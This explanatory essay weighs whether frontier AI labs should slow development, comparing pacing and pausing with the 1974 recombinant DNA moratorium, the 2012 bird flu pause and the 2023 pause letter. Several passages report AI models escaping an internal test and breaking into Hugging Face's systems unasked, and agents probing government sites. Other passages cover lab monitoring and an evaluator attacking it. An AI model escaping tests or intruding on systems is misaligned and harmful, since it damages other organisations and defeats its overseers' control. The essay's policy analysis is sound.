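# Should AI labs slow down when their own leaders say the pace is too fast?

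## What it means for a lab to slow down

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, compete with them. The group is small partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

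In September 2026 the heads of all these companies except Meta publicly agreed that frontier AI may be advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep up, as Business Standard reported, but their companies kept competing. A lab does many things at once and can slow one of them while the rest continue at full speed, so whether it should slow down depends a good deal on the activity in question.

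### How a model comes about

Work on a model starts with research. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, divide this work into two skills: writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying. They think AI is improving at both, though the evidence on taste is less clear.

In the next stage, pretraining, the lab feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and other data, and training software adjusts the network's connections until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the stage that creates the model's intelligence. On this view, later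 stages mostly draw out abilities the pretrained model already has.

Further training, which the labs call post-training, draws out the model's abilities. Staff train the model on chosen examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the software rewards the successful ones, such as correct answers to math problems or code that runs. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

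The lab can then use the model internally to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. Public release comes last. Fist and Khan estimate that the companies use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. In practice, the stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using the model Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

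### Slowing one stage at a time

A lab can slow pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or internal use separately. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer but continued with smaller training runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had also restricted internal use by suspending research-cluster jobs that let models execute code or reach the internet, then allowing the jobs back one by one.

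The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on which stage of development it limits. Pachocki proposes something close to a cap on pretraining alone, a common limit based on perplexity and other measurements. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −log *p*. Log-perplexity is the average of those errors over a test text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. But he concedes that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity at all. A lab could therefore stay within a limit based only on perplexity and still build much stronger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends this some support, since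 it attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to using more computing power when the model runs.

Holding back a release does even less to slow the lab itself. If a lab finishes a model in March and moves the launch from April to July, customers wait three more months, but the lab's engineers still use the model to build the next one. That help is already large. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. A fourfold gain in staff productivity need not mean fourfold progress, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run experiments, but none of the gain depends on the public having the model.

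When a lab delays a release, it forgoes income, and other developers lose the chance to train their own models on the new one's outputs, a shortcut known as distillation. The delay may therefore slow followers more than the leader, and it widens the gap between what the lab has and what everyone else has. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would be a slowdown of this limited kind. Delaying releases would not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

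### Pausing, pacing and what the time is for

A pause completely stops a stated activity, such as training models above a given size, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping training or research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

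An outsider with enough access can establish whether a lab has paused, because the activity is either running or not. Pacing is harder to verify because it means going slower than the lab otherwise would have, and nobody observes that other speed. Amodei himself expects that progress "will still seem fast". Fist and Khan, who want the US government to prepare for pacing, call the word vague. They propose specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging labs to move people and chips from those activities to safety work or to practical uses of AI.

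In practice, "pacing" and "pausing" overlap, since a lab can pace its work as a whole by pausing one part of it. OpenAI titled its August announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "paused some frontier RL training".

The main purpose of the extra time is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test, and nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it on alignment. His argument depends heavily on that condition, because a lab that slows its training but moves the staff to new products gains little safety.

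The labs think time is short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. Amodei writes that this is starting to happen, while OpenAI, according to Business Standard, says the fully autonomous form is not happening today. Both statements can be true, because AI can do a large share of the coding and experiments while people still direct the research. Both companies worry about a loop in which using a model internally helps researchers build a better one, which they then use in the same way. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

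### Alone, on condition, or together

In a unilateral slowdown, a lab or country slows down regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI's August pause was unilateral. Altman said the industry must coordinate on shared safety standards, but the company did not wait for them, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes. A lab can begin such a slowdown immediately and without anyone's consent, but it risks its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability.

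In a conditional slowdown, a lab promises to slow down only if its rivals do the same, which protects its lead. But two labs can both make this promise sincerely and keep it without ever slowing down, because each is waiting for the other. For either to slow down, one has to go first or both have to agree on a date.

In a coordinated slowdown, several labs or countries slow down together, by agreement or under law. This takes more to set up than the other two kinds. Pachocki's common limit, for example, requires a shared measure, but labs currently measure perplexity on different test data. Publishing the figures also shows competitors where a lab stands, a drawback he acknowledges and accepts. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

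### What a leader's words commit to

A leader who says "the pace is too fast" is making a judgement about the world, not a promise to slow down, so the company breaks no promise by starting its next training run on schedule. This need not be hypocrisy, because someone can consistently believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and that a single lab's restraint would only let another lab take its place. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow alone. But anyone who holds this position ought to accept a workable joint slowdown when one is on offer.

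"We would slow if others did" makes that obligation explicit. But the condition can stay unmet forever unless the speaker specifies whether "others" includes Chinese developers, how much they must slow, and who decides whether they have. Amodei's second essay contains a different conditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Rivals can't influence that condition, and outsiders can't directly see whether it has been met.

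A company that says "We will slow" commits itself, and if it names an activity and a date, outsiders can hold it to that commitment. Altman's August post went beyond a promise by announcing a pause that OpenAI had already begun.

Real statements are often harder to sort. When Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace", the "we" could be Anthropic or the whole industry, and the only step the essay commits Anthropic to taking on its own is admitting outside evaluators. According to Business Today, Anthropic has also said that it may slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, but "may" does not commit it to doing either.

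### Four tests

Four questions make very different cases comparable: what did the lab or its leader promise, what did they give up, who could check the promise, and what did rivals do?

A usable promise to slow down specifies the activity, the stage, the duration and the condition for starting again. When OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That statement includes a condition for resuming, but OpenAI alone judges whether it is met.

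What a lab gives up matters because it can always announce that it is pausing something it had no plans to do. It may give up income, research time, computing power or part of its lead. For instance, Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this, but says that at other times it does not and that circumstances have sometimes forced its hand.

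Outsiders cannot easily check whether a lab has slowed down, because most of the work it might slow happens internally. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what information developers should disclose about the models they use internally. One answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's and checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments. Such access can reveal faults. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Mowshowitz argues that the labs have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have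 trade secrets to protect.

One lab's restraint may slow the frontier or only change who leads it, depending on what its rivals do. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, an August 2026 headline in the trade publication PYMNTS, describes the less encouraging outcome. A rival that does slow down may have its own reasons. Fortune (2026) reported training pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and some in the industry credited the employees' letter. But both companies had also just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which could have led each to pause regardless of the letter or what the other company did.

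## When scientists paused their own research: DNA in 1974 and bird flu in 2012

Biologists have at least twice agreed to stop part of their own research because they feared it might release something dangerous. No law enforced either pause, yet both lasted as long as the people who called them wanted. Both also took place in publicly funded science, where researchers may lose some prestige in a slow year but nobody loses a market.

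### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, together with DNA from bacteria. Part of the plan was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories everywhere use and that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule out a danger to his own staff, and shelved that part of the work. He slowed down unilaterally, but he gave up little by doing so. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg carried on with the experiment that really interested him, which put bacterial genes into the virus, and it contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980.

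Berg's restraint did not stop others. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to splice genes. They cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. They then carried the spliced DNA into bacteria on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself. Other scientists began asking for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

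Boyer described the technique at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered a small group in April 1974. Berg recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder telling the group that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

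They did so that July. Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) as a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it;
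- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, which might carry it into bacteria that live in people.

Researchers could still splice other animal DNA into bacteria, though the signers wanted them to weigh it carefully first. The rest of molecular biology could continue as before. The pause had no fixed end date and would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers asked for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the deferral would hold back some worthwhile science.

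### Why the laboratories complied

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Some were suspicious of the motives behind it. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, who had heard it said in Europe that the Americans had got the first interesting results and were now running "a closed shop", using a moratorium to keep everyone else from taking up the technique. Weissmann himself complained that July that Europeans risked falling behind.

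It helped that the signers were binding themselves, including Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the technique and stood to gain most from using it. There was also little money to lose, since nobody had yet put the new methods to practical use. Most of the field's funding was public, and the NIH, which funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and some European laboratories, could withhold support.

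Publication probably mattered as much as funding. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it wrote its guidelines, calls priority of discovery "the paramount personal reward" of research, and a scientist secures priority by publishing a full account of the evidence. Anyone who quietly did a deferred experiment could therefore get credit for it only by revealing the breach. For academic scientists, the need to publish nearly took the place of inspections, which the field didn't have.

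Researchers also had a selfish reason to observe the pause. *Trust in Science*, an article on later calls for a ban on editing human embryos, quotes Berg's recollection that they feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. The pause was also short, lasting only seven months.

### Asilomar and the rules that replaced the pause

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed both the pause and any joint declaration. Most of the others voted to resume work under strict conditions.

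*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the principle behind the conditions, that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. For minimal-risk work, it was enough to wear a laboratory coat and not eat at the bench. High-risk work required airlocks, showers on the way out and lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside. The participants also wanted a biological barrier, strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected to have such strains soon and thought the strains could make experiments many orders of magnitude safer. A short list of experiments stayed off limits, including any that cloned DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes.

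NIH turned this into guidelines in the summer of 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria that had, on average, only a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the lab. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed, so researchers followed the guidelines mainly because of NIH's grants and professional habit.

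So the moratorium ended before anyone had shown the experiments to be safe. Berg admits that the conference had little data. The moratorium ended because the scientists had a date to meet, a plausible way of containing the danger, and a funder willing to make containment a condition of its funding. Others still objected after the agreement, and Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and attempts to get the courts to forbid the work.

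International rivalry had not broken the pause, but it later helped loosen the rules. In November 1977 an advisory committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) called for much lighter containment. The next month, its representative told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that remained barred in the United States for lack of suitable laboratories. A joint workshop in January 1978 concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself. By December NIH had relaxed its guidelines and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to prove they were needed. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO used scientific competition as political leverage throughout.

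The relaxation turned out well. In EMBO's own experiment, whose results its committee discussed in 1980, none of the spliced molecules tested was as infective as the original virus's DNA. By 2004 Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. But the competitive pressure would have been the same if the molecules had been dangerous.

### What Asilomar left out

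Baltimore told the conference that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting would not discuss that use. One working group wanted the final declaration to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers kept this out. Berg instead offered a sentence about experiments that should not be done with the containment "available today", which left open whether they might be acceptable later.

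Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had by then started a weapons programme based on recombinant DNA. It is not clear whether Soviet scientists did any of the deferred experiments during those seven months, but "universally observed" can only describe scientists who published openly. Weapons scientists did not need NIH grants or papers in *Science*. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month after the conference. The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme either.

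Apart from the press, the public had little part in the meeting. Berg chose the final list of guests. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of genetic engineering, sent a document that, according to the organiser Sydney Brenner, most people "just read and threw away". None of its members attended, and one of them said that a lone left-winger among 150 guests would have been "a set-up". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the ethics of altering human beings, a central subject of debate at the start of the 1970s, gave way to questions of laboratory safety and regulation. Shortly before the conference, a citizen from Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists had urged the public to begin discussing the moral and political side. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) locates Asilomar's legacy more in its approach of scientists governing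 themselves than in any particular rule.

Berg answers such criticism by saying that the other issues were still far off, while the planned experiments were close and three days was barely enough to deal with them. This seems fair for gene therapy and modified crops, but much less convincing for weapons, given what Baltimore said from the platform. Still, the narrow agenda probably helped the participants to agree at all. Cobb suggests that even one more eminent opponent of regulation in the room might have undermined the result.

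### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced versions that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of the teams' papers.

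On 20 January 2012, while the argument continued, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. Under the terms quoted in CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), they would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread among ferrets. Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that the researchers were worried the government might step in.

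The 2012 pause was easier to comply with than the one in 1974. It concerned only one property of one virus, and the lead researchers on both disputed studies had signed the statement. An NIH institute had sponsored both studies, and NIH announced the same day that it would abide by the pause. The teams had already obtained and written up the disputed results, and their statement did not offer to delay publication, so the pause delayed only their next experiments. In March the advisory board reversed itself and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full.

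The sixty-day limit was a compromise. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that paid for the work, said researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, thought sixty days was too short to produce an international plan, and he was right. The signers extended the pause, and by October Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the conditions for safe work "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Governments had not agreed on those conditions. A Dutch commission still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level appropriate, while Canada's health agency required the highest.

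In January 2013, a year after the first announcement, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over. They decided for themselves that their condition had been met, much as OpenAI reserved the right to do when it halted training in September 2026. But they did not control research funding, and they intended to resume only in countries with clear rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* noted that the United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet one of them. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that Kawaoka, who had helped end the pause, still could not restart his studies because the government had not finished its funding rules.

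Those rules came in February 2013. Any proposal likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals now needed approval from above the funding agency and had to meet seven criteria (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Two of the criteria were that the virus could evolve naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the same question.

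The US government imposed the next pause, so it did not depend on scientists' agreement. In 2014 federal laboratories reported a run of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and a mild flu strain contaminated with H5N1. On 17 October the White House stopped funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and the health department issued its new framework in December 2017. The pause covered only research the government paid for. Epstein notes that the same is true of the 2024 policy, and that reaching private laboratories would take new regulations or a new law.

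### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few labs would have to join an agreement, and several of their leaders have raised the alarm themselves, as Berg did. They can also cite an actual incident, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, whereas Berg's committee had no accident to cite.

AI labs could also list activities to defer, though the list would be harder to draw up. A biologist knows before starting whether an experiment involves tumour-virus DNA, but an AI lab cannot be sure before training what the finished model will be able to do. It can know how much computing power the training run will use, and the 2023 call for a six-month pause relied on roughly that sort of limit.

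AI labs are not comparable to these scientists in how they are funded. No public agency pays for most frontier training, so none can make a pause a condition of the next grant. Like Epstein's private laboratories, AI labs are beyond the reach of funding rules. They could also lose customers and investors by pausing. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work for disputes "beset with economic self-interest".

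An AI lab could also benefit from breaking a pause without publishing anything. It could secretly train a stronger model and immediately use it to write code and run experiments. In 1974, cheating was pointless because a molecular biologist who hid a forbidden result gained almost nothing from it. An AI pause would lack that check, and outside evaluators with real access would have to replace it.

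It is also unclear when an AI pause should end. The scientists at Asilomar knew they could resume once they had a weakened bacterium, and they had good reason to expect one within months. Alignment researchers have no comparable goal that the labs agree would be sufficient. An AI pause would then look more like the 2012 pause, when the deadline passed, governments disagreed about what counted as safe, and the researchers eventually decided for themselves that they had waited long enough.

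## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter asking AI labs to pause. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent. But the people who called the 1974 moratorium that preceded the conference were pausing their own work, and nobody in charge of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed the 2023 letter.

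### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing systems safer and more accurate. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit the labs' compliance.

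Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day the news broke that the signers did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify the pause. The Future of Life Institute answered the first point two days later. Most researchers, it said, accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a threshold. Verification was harder because the means of checking the pause did not yet exist. The signers wanted governments to start tracking large pools of computing power, but they listed this among the things to build during the pause.

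The signers also quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, which said that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had conceded less than this suggests, since it wrote only that a limit "may" be important, and a limit on growth is a form of pacing rather than a pause. The company also wrote that coordinating to slow down "at critical junctures" would likely matter, but it did not say who would decide when one had arrived.

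### What the labs did

No frontier lab joined the pause as a company. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn wrote. An Anthropic spokesman said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

Elon Musk signed the call for a pause. A few weeks earlier, on 9 March, he had founded a company called X.AI in Nevada, according to a business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have done little to hold back X.AI, which had no model, and would have given it six months to catch up. This doesn't show that Musk signed for that reason, as he had warned about AI for years.

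At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April, Altman responded to a claim in an earlier version of the letter that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that sense, Gizmodo reported. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and noted that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, although that wait delayed only the product.

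If Altman was right about GPT-5, OpenAI was already doing much of what the signers wanted. It could have promised to continue for six months without giving up much, and that might have made it easier for Google and Anthropic to do the same. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training, which a joint public commitment would relieve. Altman, however, gave no date and offered no way to check his claim.

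Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, expected a six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of AI progress. He valued the proposal almost entirely as a precedent and as groundwork for later cooperation.

When the six months ended in September, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said the companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". No government had imposed the moratorium either. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists political gains, including hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, complaining of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

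### The extinction statement

Lab leaders did sign a different statement two months after the letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as signers.

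The sentence contains no request to stop or slow anything, which is probably why the same people could sign it so easily. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier to raise concerns about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared them. It succeeded, but the signers took on no obligation.

### What would the labs have done with the time?

Linguist Emily Bender and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the letter's premise on Twitter, saying the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already happening, Kahn reported. The Future of Life Institute replied that it took those harms seriously too. AI researcher Andrew Ng thought a pause would hold back useful applications in health care and education. He saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, which he also opposed.

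Others accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but thought a six-month pause would be wasted. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

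Belrose (2023) made a similar argument at the time in *AI pause will likely backfire*. It held that researchers learn to align models by testing ideas and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and, in Belrose's view, produced mostly theory that held up poorly.

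This is a good argument about alignment research, but the letter's signers mostly wanted to use the time to set up auditors, safety protocols, liability rules and new regulators. A government can license training runs or track chips without a deceptive model to examine. The Future of Life Institute did concede that these measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

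### The overhang argument

Critics also argued that a pause would only postpone progress, which would then come all at once. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while the largest training runs were on hold, so the first run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. Writers on AI call this built-up potential an overhang.

OpenAI had used this idea before the letter appeared. In its February essay, quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that developing advanced AI sooner was more likely to keep later progress gradual, "due to less of a compute overhang". Altman was later raising money to manufacture more AI chips, and a reader in the discussion asked why someone worried about an overhang would do that.

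To see how an overhang builds up, suppose the largest training run before a pause has size 1. The size of the next run depends on how much computation a dollar buys, how efficiently the algorithms use it, and how much the lab spends. Belrose puts the doubling time for computation per dollar at 2.5 years. If algorithmic efficiency and budgets each double every year, then after a pause of *t* years the lab could do a run of size 2^(*t*/2.5) × 2^*t* × 2^*t*.

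| What keeps growing during the pause | Possible run after six months | Possible run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.6 | 18 |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 2.3 | 147 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. For a three-year pause, a commenter on the essay *Against argument from overhang risk* multiplied 64 for chips, 64 for algorithms and 8 for budgets to get a factor of about 32,000. The budget figure matches the one in the table. The chip figure assumes three new generations in three years, each four times better than the last. Belrose's rate gives a chip factor of 2.3 over the same period.

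For a six-month pause, the overhang in this example is at most a factor of 2.3. The same commenter considered a 64-fold increase larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so 2.3 is small compared with the jumps labs were already making. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of six months, although the signers called for "at least" six months.

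Even for a long pause, the overhang argument holds only if chips and algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing after the biggest customers have stopped scaling up. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that they wouldn't, because a pause would reduce investment in chips and research and discourage people from entering the field. Commenters replied that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, also sells to gamers, that companies would still need chips to run existing models, and that a ban on only the largest runs would leave most research on algorithms alone. For a pause like the one in the letter, the commenters' argument is stronger.

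The overhang objection also assumes that labs could use the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a lab that resumes training catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped. The truth probably lies in between, since a huge training run goes better if the lab has recently done one a tenth of the size. Opponents of a pause also object that it costs a lab its lead, but they can't press both objections at full strength. A lab that fully catches up loses its lead only temporarily, and a lab that resumes at the old rate creates no overhang.

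The overhang problem depends on the pause ending suddenly. Raising the ceiling on training runs in steps would release the overhang gradually, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a careful schedule. A voluntary pause with a fixed end date is especially exposed to this problem, since every lab can start its next run at once when the pause ends.

Finally, the argument depends on a late jump being worse than an earlier, steadier climb. Suppose models become dangerous at 50 units. In the example, a lab that never pauses gets there after about two years and four months. A lab that pauses for three years cannot get there until the pause ends, so the world gains about eight months. But researchers lose the time they would have spent with models at 10 or 30 units, learning how they fail and using them to help align the next ones. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic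 misalignment to sudden jumps of this kind, so on that view the trade is a bad one. Someone who thinks dangerous models could arrive during the pause should value the delay more.

History offers little support for the idea that AI progress would rebound sharply after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War while aircraft engineers developed the jet engine, then rose very quickly from 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Even then, it did not quite return to its earlier trend. The paper concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. This is useful evidence against assuming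 a rebound by default, but the search tested the idea only weakly because few of those technologies had gone through anything like a temporary ban.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

Amodei says he changed his position because the models have changed. Current ones, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* also gave a tactical reason for waiting. It accepted that the world was far from prepared for dangerous models, but warned that calling for a pause immediately might produce only a partial one, binding in some countries and not in others.

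But waiting made an agreement harder to reach. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute described the companies able to train beyond GPT-4 as "a very small pool of actors". X.AI was then a few weeks old and had no frontier model to protect. By 2026 it was one of the labs that would have to agree to a joint slowdown.

Much of the preparation did not depend on better models either. For example, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and the labs could have copied that arrangement in 2023 without pausing training. His objection justifies continuing to train models that year, but it doesn't explain why the labs put off building ways to verify a later slowdown. When he proposed the evaluators, he feared that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

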